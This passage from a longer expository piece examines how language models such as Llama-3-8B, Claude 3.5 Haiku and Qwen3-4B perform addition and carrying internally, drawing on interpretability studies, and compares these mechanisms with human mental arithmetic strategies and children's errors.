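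This looks like the problem-size effect, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may handle easy and hard sums by different mechanisms. If the model were counting, though, how early the answer becomes readable should depend on the smaller number. The answer to 400 + 3 should become readable before the answer to 48 + 49, and comparing small sums with large ones can't test that. The intermediate numbers don't look like a count. Counting up from 143 to solve 143 + 81 would produce numbers that climb steadily to 224, but the numbers that Baeumel and colleagues could read from the early and middle layers had little to do with the answer.

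The layer also depends on how researchers look for it. In Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues' probes could read the answer from layer 16. The probes in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) first got more than half the answers right at layer 19. In *All for One* (2025), Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues used the same kind of early output as Baeumel and colleagues and saw the answer emerge clearly around layer 24. The three teams used different sums as well as different tools, but the eight-layer spread within this one model is nearly as large as the gap between small and large sums in GPT-NeoX.

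Where the calculation happens is a better argument against counting. Mamidanna and colleagues prevented the token positions in Llama-3-8B from exchanging information about the numbers for the first 15 layers, by replacing the activity at each position with its average over many problems that had the same token there. They then let the final position receive information from the others for two layers before cutting it off again. On additions of three numbers, the model still solved 99.5% of the problems it solved without these restrictions.

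Llama-3-8B therefore doesn't need to bring the numbers together until its 16th layer, which leaves 17 layers to add them. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* puts the boundary in nearly the same place. When its author copied the activity at the final position from one sum into another after layer 16, the model always gave the first sum's answer. If the model counted one step per layer, it could handle only sums whose smaller number is 17 or less. A network could count in bigger jumps, but then it would be decomposing the sum.

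### A table of sums or a bag of rules

The simplest form of retrieval is a table with an entry for every sum. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether language models use such a table or the column addition that children learn, and concluded that the models use neither. They studied Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and reported mostly on Llama-3-8B.

Nikankin and colleagues' circuit for Llama-3-8B had a faithfulness of 0.96 but still contained whole MLPs, each with thousands of neurons. They narrowed it down by patching one neuron at a time. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for high faithfulness, or about 3,200 neurons over 16 layers.

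Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers up to 300. Many responded to simple patterns that covered a large number of sums. One responded to additions whose total was in or near the 250s, and raised the scores of the tokens from 250 to 259. Another responded to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. They call such patterns heuristics, and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

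Several heuristics together can produce an answer that no single one can. Suppose that for 36 + 59 one neuron raises the scores of totals from 90 to 99 and another raises the scores of totals that end in 5. Only 95 gets both increases. In the real model many more neurons take part, and each raises the score of the right answer slightly.

To test how widely this account applies, Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to match neurons to heuristics. The heuristics were based on ranges, remainders, digit patterns, pairs of identical numbers and, for division, small sets of answers. A neuron matched a heuristic if at least 60% of the problems it responded to most strongly, or contributed to most, fitted the rule. By this criterion, 91% of the top neurons implemented at least one heuristic.

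That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the list of possible heuristics is long. It includes ranges of several lengths and remainders for 11 divisors, so a neuron has many chances to match one. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the categories by what people can recognize, and that a method without this bias would be better.

The ablation tests are more convincing. In one, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on sums that fitted the heuristic, and by less on sums that didn't. In the other, they picked a sum, worked out which heuristics should apply to it, and switched off some of the neurons for those heuristics. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't apply. If the categories were arbitrary, they shouldn't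 have predicted which neurons a particular sum needed.

Whether this counts as memory is debatable. The circuit has only 3,200 neurons, so it can't have a separate one for each of the 90,601 additions of two numbers from 0 to 300. But each neuron links a stored pattern to a stored set of answers. Nikankin and colleagues therefore place the method between memorization and a robust algorithm.

The way Llama-3-8B does arithmetic is closer to the psychologist Jamie Campbell's model of competing memories than to the theory of a mental addition table. In both Llama-3-8B and Campbell's model, many candidate answers gain some support, and the one with the most support becomes the answer. But Campbell's model stores whole sums, while a heuristic neuron responds to a property that thousands of sums may share.

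The bag of heuristics also develops differently from children's arithmetic, which most psychologists think moves from counting to memory. Nikankin and colleagues checked saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, starting with the first that could do arithmetic reasonably well, and found no early method that the heuristics might have replaced. The neurons that survived to the end of training accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution in the earlier copies. However, even after training, Pythia got only 30% of additions in this range right.

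The account also explains errors poorly. The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than the sums it got right, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model failed because too few heuristics applied. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly lower on the sums it got wrong, which does little to explain why the model failed.

### Two paths to 95

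Lindsey and colleagues studied one sum in much more detail. They trained 30 million features to stand in for Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLPs. A feature is an artificial neuron that is usually inactive and often responds to one recognizable thing, such as a number that ends in 9. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a total near 92. The other path finds the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate what the researchers call a lookup table feature, which activates a feature for totals ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

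The estimate can be rough, but it has to be within 5 of the right total. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85.

Anthropic's researchers tested the two paths by suppressing features and rerunning the sum. Without the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed right, which suggests that the estimate comes from somewhere else. The new last digit matches 9 + 9, but this may be a coincidence, since without the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

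Here is how the method compares with the two human strategies it most resembles:

| | Human retrieval | Human decomposition | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| What memory supplies | The whole answer, 95 | Answers to easier sums, such as 36 + 60 = 96 | The last digit, 5, for any numbers ending in 6 and 9 |
| Numbers on the way | None | Exact ones, such as 96 | A rough total, near 92, and an exact last digit |
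| Order of steps | A single step | One after another | Two paths side by side |

Lindsey and colleagues liken the lookup feature to retrieval, since many people also know the addition table for one-digit numbers by heart. The likeness is partial, because a person who remembers 6 + 9 remembers 15, while the feature supplies only the 5. Most adults also say they decompose sums such as 6 + 9 instead of remembering them.

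The method also resembles decomposition, because it replaces a hard problem with two easier ones. But a person who decomposes 36 + 59 works with exact numbers and has to finish each step before starting the next. No strategy in the psychologists' standard list combines a rough total with an exact last digit, though a person could calculate that way.

### Sums that nobody wrote as sums

The same lookup feature is active in many texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helps the model predict that a period that began at minute 6 will end at minute 45, because the earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It is also active in a table of business costs that rise by a fixed amount each month.

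The most informative case is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Claude could have memorized that date, since citations recur in its training text. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by replacing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was adding. This is good evidence against plain retrieval.

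Lindsey and colleagues also traced (4 + 5) × 3, which the model correctly completes with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also feed into the calculation of 27 when other features indicate that a multiplication follows. An easier sum supplies an intermediate number for a later step, as expected if the model decomposes the problem. However, the evidence is a single graph, which the researchers call suggestive.

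This finding is compatible with *All for One* if intermediate totals arise at the final position, once all the numbers are there. A person who adds three numbers would probably add the first two and remember the total. A transformer could do that at the position of the second number, before it reads the third. But in the stripped-down model of Mamidanna and colleagues, that position never received the first number, and the model performed almost as well as the original.

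An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Claude, so the changes in Claude's own answers are the best evidence that Claude itself uses these paths. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Their graph shows that one model adds 36 and 59 this way, but it might compute other sums differently.

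*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes it less likely that the replacement created these features. The study examined the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. It found neurons for the last digit and the tens digit of the total, as in Claude, and others that track remainders, such as whether the total is odd or even. But the study was looking for features of these kinds, so it might have missed others.

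### A circuit for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* proposes that language models split a sum by column. In 347 + 231, separate groups of MLP neurons would handle 7 + 1, 4 + 3 and 3 + 2. To find the groups, the researchers gave several models 1,000 additions and selected the neurons whose activity best distinguished the different pairs of digits in each column.

They then tested each group by copying its activity from one sum to another. The answer to 347 + 231 is 578, and the answer to 261 + 512 is 773. If the units group really controls the last digit, copying only that group's activity from the second sum to the first should change 578 to 573. In *Modular Arithmetic*, the model gave exactly the intended answer this often:

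| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

When the intervention failed, it seldom produced another mixture of digits. In Llama-3-8B, copying the hundreds group raised the probability of the intended answer from 0.2% to 45.8%, while no other mixture gained more than about 5 points. Copying the units group was less selective, raising the probability of the intended answer by 31 points but also adding 11 points to the answer in which the tens digit had changed too.

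These groups are very large for circuits. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons assigned to a digit made up about 60% of a layer on average, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Surprisingly, intervening on so many neurons affects mainly one digit. The test also used sums without carries, in which the columns are independent, so the groups could look separate more easily than they would in general.

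The result supports decomposition, but not in the order children learn. A child finishes the units before starting on the tens, while these groups work on all three digits at once. The groups also seem to depend on what the model has to output. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, and it had a large group for the hundreds digit but none for the units, which it doesn't need yet when it writes the first digit.

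*Modular Arithmetic* also offers a way to reconcile these groups with the bag of heuristics. A neuron that responds to totals with a remainder of 4 after division by 5 responds to totals that end in 4 or 9, so it could belong to the units group. One that responds to totals from 200 to 290 could belong to the hundreds group. On this view, at least some heuristics are fragments of the digit circuits. In what they describe as a small exploratory study, the researchers looked at the 20 most selective neurons in each group and layer, and the neurons' response patterns usually matched their group's digit. For example, a neuron for even totals was in the units group, and one for totals from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group.

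Not every heuristic neuron can rely on a single column of digits. Nikankin and colleagues found one in the subtraction circuit that responds to answers divisible by 8, such as 192, 288 and 336. Whether a three-digit number is divisible by 8 depends on all three digits. Another neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and detecting that range requires both the hundreds and the tens columns.

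*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* gives another reason to doubt that the digits are fully independent. Its author edited answers inside Llama-3-8B. To turn 423 into 453, for example, he removed the pattern of activity for a 2 in the tens place and added the pattern for a 5. These edits worked when he had learned the patterns from answers with the same hundreds digit. They failed when the patterns came from answers with a different hundreds digit, unless he first applied a rotation fitted to convert one set of patterns into the other. A random rotation didn't help. So even if separate neurons work out each digit, the model stores a digit in a form that depends on the digit to its left.

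### Rival accounts or one mechanism?

Three accounts now describe addition in language models of similar size: heuristic neurons, digit circuits, and the helix, which places numbers on circles. A single neuron can fit all three, although they sound incompatible. The neuron for even totals, for example, follows a heuristic about remainders and belongs to the group for the units digit. Its activity also rises and falls with a period of 2, like a position on the smallest of the helix's circles.

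Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found direct evidence for this link. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and might be expected to move six places round it.

Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's activity from a question about months into an ordinary addition. The model then answered with the total for the months, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers, so the model hadn't yet converted them when the activity was copied. In 63% of the cases where the model answered a question about months wrongly,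 it had computed the correct total but failed to convert it.

The addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP. They form separate clusters, each of which computes the total's position on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. These periods suit base 10 rather than the 12 months of the year or the 7 days of the week. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

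The heuristics and the helix therefore look like two descriptions of the same computation. The helix describes how the model encodes numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with that code. The digit groups seem to be a third description, which sorts neurons by the part of the answer they affect. The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 together determine the last digit, so neurons that write to them should mainly affect that digit.

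Researchers still disagree about how much each account explains. Nikankin and colleagues argue that Fourier features are only part of a more complex mechanism. This is supported by some evidence from Feucht and colleagues, who had to make the circular signals ten times stronger than normal to change the model's answers by moving numbers round the circles. They take this as a hint that these features may not be enough by themselves. The accounts also differ on how organized the method is. A bag of heuristics has no particular structure, but the clusters that Feucht and colleagues describe and the groups in *Modular Arithmetic* both suggest that the heuristics have an order that looking at one neuron at a time would miss.

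The study of months is also relevant to human strategies. A person who can't recite the months quickly might number them, add, and subtract 12. Llama starts the same way, adding 6 and 8 to get 14. The 14 is a real intermediate number, since copying it elsewhere changes the answer. The guess based on the model's own geometry was wrong, and one based on school arithmetic would have done better. But the model does the addition using circles and clusters of neurons that appear in no model of human strategies.

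### Symbols, words and code

Memorizing strings such as "36 + 59 = 95" wouldn't help a model when the same sum appeared in a word problem. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. Accuracy depended on the format. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 65% in word problems and 97% in code.

Naganna and colleagues ranked the most important neurons separately for each format and kept those on all three lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. For addition and subtraction, shared sets of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to preserve nearly all of the late layers' performance, and removing them reduced performance far more than removing random neurons.

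Naganna and colleagues next took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that models use the same circuit for the different formats, but in different states.

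The conclusion about a shared circuit seems right, but the 97% is weaker evidence about why the models failed. The shared neurons help write the answer, so copying their activations from a successful attempt at the same problem may simply copy the right answer. The mistake could have happened earlier, for instance when the model worked out from the story which numbers to add.

*All for One* suggests that this earlier stage differs between formats. The stripped-down version of Llama-3-8B handled "The sum of A and B is" perfectly, but it solved only 0.5% of the word problems and 0.1% of the Python additions that the full model got right. These formats need more exchange of information before the numbers reach the final position, even if mostly the same neurons then add them.

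The heuristics were less stable across formats than the neurons. When Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons of Llama-3-8B separately in each of three formats, only 54% of those for addition received exactly the same set of labels every time, and the average over the four operations was 31%. An exact match is a demanding standard because a neuron can have several labels, and the labels did overlap well above chance. Still, a label such as "responds to totals in this range" may describe how a neuron behaves on one kind of prompt better than what it does in general.

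## Carrying inside models

If a network added by the school method, it would work from right to left, computing the carry from the units before the carry from the tens. Each carry would be a whole number, either 0 or 1 in a sum of two numbers and 0, 1 or 2 in a sum of three. The network would also finish each column before starting the next, because a column's total depends on the carry from the column to its right.

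A model that writes the highest digit first can't follow this order in its output, because it needs the carry from columns it hasn't written yet. It could run the whole school method internally before writing anything, or estimate the carry some other way.

### Looking one digit ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose that models take a short cut. To write a digit, a model uses the column immediately to the right and ignores everything beyond it. If t is the raw sum of that next column, and the carry into it could be anything from 0 to m, then the carry out of it is one of

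⌊t/10⌋ or ⌊(t + m)/10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. When the two agree, the model uses that carry. When they differ, it picks one at random.

For two numbers, m is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so they carry 1 to the hundreds whether or not the units carry, and the model can safely write 4 as the hundreds digit. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so they carry 1 if the units carry and 0 if they don't. The model would therefore be expected to write 3 instead of 4 half the time.

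Baeumel and colleagues tested this on five kinds of sum, with 100 examples of each. The table shows how often Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write single digits, got the first digit right:

| Kind of sum | Example | Rule predicts | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens make 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
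| Tens make 9, and a carry arrives | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Tens make 9, and no carry arrives | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

The models made errors on the sums that the rule picks out, but they did much better than chance or a fixed habit would. A model that always assumed there was no carry would get every sum of the last kind right and every sum of the kind above it wrong, averaging 50%. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84%, so they must have been getting some information from the units, which, according to the rule, they ignore. Probes give weak evidence of the same thing. While the models were producing the first digit, probes could predict the last digit up to 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

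The rule seems to fit better on random sums, but the close match is partly luck. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that it should get 97.4% of first digits right, and the models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. Their calculation treats all 19 possible column totals, from 0 to 18, as equally likely, when 9 is the most common, since 10 of the 100 pairs of digits produce it. The rule therefore has to guess on 10% of sums and should score about 95%, but three of the four measured scores are clearly higher.

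Llama-3-8B, which writes all three digits as one token, got at least 99% of first digits right on all five kinds of sum. To test carrying between tokens, Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums such as 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where it has to write 223 before 016. The carry starts in the tens, passes through hundreds digits that add up to 9, and changes the last digit of the first token. Accuracy on that digit fell sharply, but not when the carry came straight from the hundreds. So Llama-3 can follow a cascading carry inside a token but struggles to follow one between tokens, which suggests that the limit depends on what the model has to output next.

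### Close calls in larger models

Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. They looked at the first wrong digit in each answer and at the total of the column to its right, including any carry into that column. In what they call a close carry error, the digit is 1 too high and the total is 9, or the digit is 1 too low and the total is 10.

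Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were carrying errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the numbers, adding digits from different columns. Together, the two kinds of error account for 87.9% of Claude's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini's.

The models' carrying errors were much more common when a column's total was 9 or 10. This suggests that the models estimate whether a column reaches 10, and that the estimate is unreliable only when the total is close to 10. A person who sometimes forgets to carry, by contrast, could do so whether the total is 10 or 16.

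Bie and colleagues also checked whether one such error makes another more likely. If a model has a fixed chance p of failing at each close call, it should correctly answer a sum with n close calls with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, for example, it would get 74% of sums with 15 close calls right. They selected sums with exactly 15 close calls and counted how many of these each model handled correctly before its first mistake. The counts fitted independent failures well for Gemma 3 27B and roughly for most of the other models. But some of these models can reason in text before they answer, so the errors may not all come from a single forward pass.

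### A carry with a fractional part

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a quantity that models might be estimating. They gave 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers and a separate token for each digit. They recorded its last layer as it wrote each digit and stopped it at its first mistake, so that no error could result from an earlier one.

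They call the quantity the carry potential. If r₁ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, r₂ the raw sum of the one after that, and so on, the carry potential is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the carry is Φ rounded down.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens digits to 14 and the units digits to 11. At the hundreds, the potential is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. This rounds down to a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6. At the tens, the potential is 11/10 = 1.1, which also gives a carry of 1. The tens then total 14 + 1 = 15, so the tens digit is 5. The units total 11, so the units digit is 1 and the answer is 651.

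The potential in the formula is just the sum of everything to the right of the hundreds, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, with the decimal point moved. A model that roughly estimates this sum can get most carries right, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku used a rough total of 92 to find the tens digit of 36 + 59.

The school method rounds at every column, so a sum of 11 in the ones column becomes a carry of 1 before it reaches the tens. The potential needs rounding only once, at the end. Until then it is a weighted sum, and a network can add its parts in any order or all at once.

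Wen and colleagues mapped the last layer's activity in two dimensions, placing similar activity close together. The points formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write. Within a cluster, points with carries of 0, 1 and 2 lay in separate strands. Points with the same raw sum formed a path through neighbouring clusters. For example, if the raw sum ends in 1, the path runs from the cluster for 1 (no carry) through the cluster for 2 (a carry of 1) to the cluster for 3 (a carry of 2). Position along the path followed the carry potential, and most of the model's errors lay in the gaps between clusters.

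### Noise near the threshold

On this account, Qwen3-4B goes wrong because its estimate of the potential is noisy. Wen and colleagues assume that the estimate is Φ plus a random error from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The model then rounds down, and it gets the carry wrong if the error has pushed the estimate past a whole number. If d is the fractional part of Φ, this happens with probability

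P(wrong carry) = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal value exceeds z. The first term covers carries that come out too low and the second covers carries that come out too high.

With σ at 0.05, a potential of 1.51 almost never leads to an error. The chance of an error is about 2% at 1.90, 16% at 1.95, and 42% at 1.99. The error rate should therefore peak at each whole number and stay near zero in between.

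The data had this shape, and the best fit, with σ at about 0.05, explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. The account predicts these errors, which made up 657 of the 705 mistakes (93%) that Wen and colleagues classified at the fifth digit. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with a somewhat looser fit. It held in the middle of the answers but not at either end. σ rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and to 0.25 with five.

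Noise of this kind could also explain why Mistral and Gemma did better than 50%. In 246 + 155, the potential at the hundreds is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01, and in 256 + 142 it is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98. Both are very close to the threshold of 1, but other sums whose tens digits add to 9 are easier. If we use a σ of 0.05, which was fitted to another model and another task, and average over all pairs of units digits, the formula predicts 69% accuracy when a carry arrives and 76% when none does. Mistral scored 77% and 71%, and Gemma scored 81% and 86%. The match is rough, but much better than a prediction of 50%. The errors that Bie and colleagues found also fit, since a column that totals 9 or 10 always puts the potential between 0.9 and 1.1.

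An easy experiment could test the two accounts against each other, because they make different predictions for sums such as 250 + 140 and 254 + 145. In both, the tens make 9 and the units produce no carry, so limited lookahead predicts errors on half of such sums. The potentials are 0.90 and 0.99, so the noise model with the same σ predicts errors on about 2% of sums like the first and 42% of sums like the second.

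### Is the carry really continuous?

The fit to the errors is good evidence that carries are harder for Qwen3-4B near a threshold, but weaker evidence that the model stores a continuous carry.

A network that computed a whole-number carry, but less reliably near the thresholds, could produce much the same map as the one Wen and colleagues found. They took their map from the last layer, just before the model turns its activity into scores for each token. Activity there mostly reflects what the model is about to output. If 6 and 7 have similar scores, the activity will lie between the clusters for 6 and 7, whatever the cause.

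The same objection applies to their steering experiment. They pushed the last layer's activity along the line from sums with an output of 4 and a carry of 1 towards sums with an output of 5 and a carry of 2. The output changed from 4 to 5, and activity near the boundary needed a smaller push. But the two ends of that line differ in output as well as carry, so the push may simply have raised the score of 5.

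Earlier layers provide better evidence. From layer 24, probes could read the correct digit with high accuracy, and the probe for the potential showed a drop in error at the same layer. Applying the model's output step early didn't reveal the digit until about layer 30. So the information is present several layers before it takes the form of an output, although probes can't show that the model uses it.

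Probes can also read the whole-number carry. At the fifth digit, a probe for the carry was right 96.8% of the time, compared with 92.1% for a probe that estimated the potential, with the estimate rounded down. This result is compatible with the continuous account, because rounding can turn a small error near a threshold into a wrong carry, and a classifier can learn the carry from a continuous value. But a researcher who looked only for a carry of 0, 1 or 2 would have found it and had little reason to look for anything else.

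Wen and colleagues also used their probes to correct the model as it wrote. One probe read the last digit of the raw sum, and another estimated the potential. They replaced the model's digit if it didn't match the raw sum plus any carry allowed by a potential within 0.1 of the estimate. Suppose the raw sum is 5 and the estimate is 1.51. The only possible carry is 1, so they would change a 7 to a 6. If the estimate were 1.95, the carry could be 1 or 2, and they would leave the 7 alone.

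For comparison, they trained a single probe to predict the correct digit and always used its prediction. The figures are the percentage of digits that were right:

| Model | Uncorrected | Raw sum and potential | Correct-digit probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3 | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.9 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.3 | 94.6 | 95.5 |

The test shows that the last layer often contains enough information to correct a wrong digit. Wen and colleagues overstate this when they call it a causal validation of their geometry. The method overrides the model's answer from outside without changing how the model calculates, and a probe that uses no information about carries did about as well, or better in Qwen3-8B.

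*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, by comparison, has causal evidence about the form of a carry, though only in a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers. In long multiplication a carry can be as large as 30, and this network stored it as an angle on a ring, at the space before each answer digit. The researchers copied the activity at one such space from problems with a carry of 5 into problems with a carry of 10, pairing problems whose sums for that column were as close as possible. In the fifth of six layers, the copy changed the answer digit to the one required by a carry of 5 in 84% of cases. The last layer could still have drawn on other positions and overridden the copy, so this is evidence that the network uses what it stores there. However, the stored quantity might be the column's total with the carry already added, which the test can't distinguish from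 the carry itself. The copy also worked less well for some other columns.

Nearly all of this network's remaining errors were also off by one, and the researchers point out that a noisy carry is only one possible explanation. The network also represents digits on a circle, where a small error in the angle turns a 6 into a 7. Off-by-one errors alone therefore aren't enough to show that the carry went wrong.

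Similar experiments on a language model have mostly failed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as it wrote out its working. Probes could read the carries, but steering along the directions the probes had found didn't change them correctly. A method that learns which part of the activity to swap produced the intended answer in 1.6% of cases at an early stage of post-training and 12.5% at the end. Ordinary activation patching produced the intended answer in none of 64 cases. The carry may be spread over too many places for these methods, the researchers may have patched the wrong places, or the model may not use a separate carry at all.

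### The school method, part by part

A researcher guided by the school method would correctly expect models to add columns well and have difficulty with carries. At the fifth digit, a probe read the last digit of Qwen3-4B's raw sum with 98.6% accuracy, and this information was usually still present when the model wrote the wrong digit. Wen and colleagues got 96.0% of digits right when they combined their raw-sum probe with the true carry, but only 90.5% when they combined a carry probe with the true raw sum.

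The school concept of a carry probably misdescribes the carry's form in Qwen3-4B. A whole-number carry does not explain why a potential of 1.98 should be harder than one of 1.51, since both give a carry of 1. The potential predicts the errors better, which on Boyle's rule is a reason to prefer it. But the potential refines the school concept rather than replacing it, because its whole-number part is still the carry.

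Training may also affect the form the carry takes. Wen and colleagues mapped two of the small addition networks that Quirke and colleagues had built. One hadn't finished training, and it had the same paths between clusters as Qwen3-4B and the same bathtub pattern of errors. The other was fully trained, and its clusters were more isolated. A network may therefore have a continuous carry until it learns to add exactly, and a model with much more practice at addition might end up with a carry closer to the one taught in school.

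Carrying isn't purely all-or-nothing in people either. When Klein and colleagues predicted response times from the sum of the units digits, adding whether the problem needed a carry didn't significantly improve the prediction. The two measures were closely correlated (0.86), so the researchers conclude that the carry effect has both a continuous and an all-or-nothing part. But the human pattern differs from the one in Qwen3-4B. People find a units column that adds up to 16 harder than one that adds up to 11, while the noise model predicts more errors at 11 because it is closer to the carry threshold.

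The order of steps is where the school method matches models least well. Small networks can come fairly close to the method. Kruthoff, for example, found one layer that added the columns and another that handled the carries. In Llama-3-8B, Yan trained separate probes for the carries from the units, tens and hundreds. All three carries became readable over the same stretch of layers and could be read with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19, about where the whole sum could be too. In Qwen3-4B, the raw sum and the carry potential appeared together at layer 24. Neither model shows a delay from one column to the next, though probes could miss a quick sequence within a few layers.

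*Modular Arithmetic* tested directly whether one column passes its carry to the next. The researchers took Llama-3-8B's neurons for the units digit and copied their activity from 347 + 415, where the units add up to 12, into 347 + 231 = 578. If the tens digit depended on a carry from these neurons, the answer should have become 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the units digit changed without adding a carry to the tens. The same happened with a carry from the tens to the hundreds. The researchers had chosen the neurons using sums without carries, so they may have missed neurons that pass on a carry. Even so, the neurons that produce a digit seem to be largely separate from whatever determines the carry, whereas in the school method both come from the same column total.

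## Do similar errors and explanations show a similar method?

Psychologists infer how people do mental arithmetic mostly from response times, errors and self-reports. Researchers can also compare a language model's errors and explanations with people's. If the model makes errors on the same sums or describes the same steps, this is evidence that it adds as people do only if other methods would be unlikely to produce the same errors or description.

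A result from GPT-3 shows why similar behavior may not mean a similar method. People tend to respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. Psychologists call this the SNARC effect and often explain it by a mental number line that runs from left to right. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, converted experiments of this kind into text and found the effect in GPT-3. They speculate about whether GPT-3 imitates such effects or has reinvented them. Its answers alone aren't enough to tell, because a model that learned the pattern from human writing could give the same answers as a model with its own number line.

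### Three things that children find hard

The main historical test of this inference for arithmetic is *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues, 2024). For each of three features that make word problems harder for children, the researchers generated 500 pairs of problems that differed in that feature but were otherwise closely matched. They compared accuracy within the pairs for 23 combinations of model and prompt. The models included LLaMA2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo, all now old, and the prompts asked for either a direct answer or step-by-step working.

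One feature was misleading wording. Suppose Alice has 5 apples and the question is how many Bob has. "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" suggests subtraction, which is correct. "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" means the same but suggests addition, and children find it harder. The models also did worse on it in 20 of the 23 combinations. The drop could be large. With step-by-step working, the accuracy of the chat version of LLaMA2 13B fell from 67.0% to 28.6%. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo correct the grammar of their problems, it sometimes replaced the misleading wording with the easier one.

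Another feature was the kind of situation the problem describes. Children find it easier to work out how many apples Alice has left after giving 3 to Bob than to compare her apples with his, even when both problems are solved by calculating 5 − 3. Most combinations showed this difference too.

The remaining feature was the need to carry, or to borrow in subtraction, which had a significant effect in only one combination. The models therefore resembled children in how the wording and the situation affected them, but not in the calculation itself.

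Opedal and colleagues suggest that training data may explain the split. Adults also stumble over misleading wording, so they may avoid it when they write, and less of it appears in training data. The carry effect may be weaker in adults and affect their writing less. It also seems to come partly from the limits of human working memory, which a transformer doesn't share. This explanation is plausible, partly because an adult who takes an extra second over 58 + 36 still writes 94, so the text doesn't show the delay.

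The researchers also asked the open models to reason as a grade-school child would, to test whether imitation could bring out the carry effect. It still didn't appear consistently, and LLaMA2 7B even did 4.4 points better on the problems with a carry.

### How strong is the carry result?

The carry problems had a careful design. Both numbers and the answer had three digits, so that memory for small sums couldn't hide the effect. The two problems in a pair also had the same wording and the same answer, so a model's preference for common answers couldn't create a difference. When the open models answered directly, they got this share right, in percent:

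| Model | No carry | Carry | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
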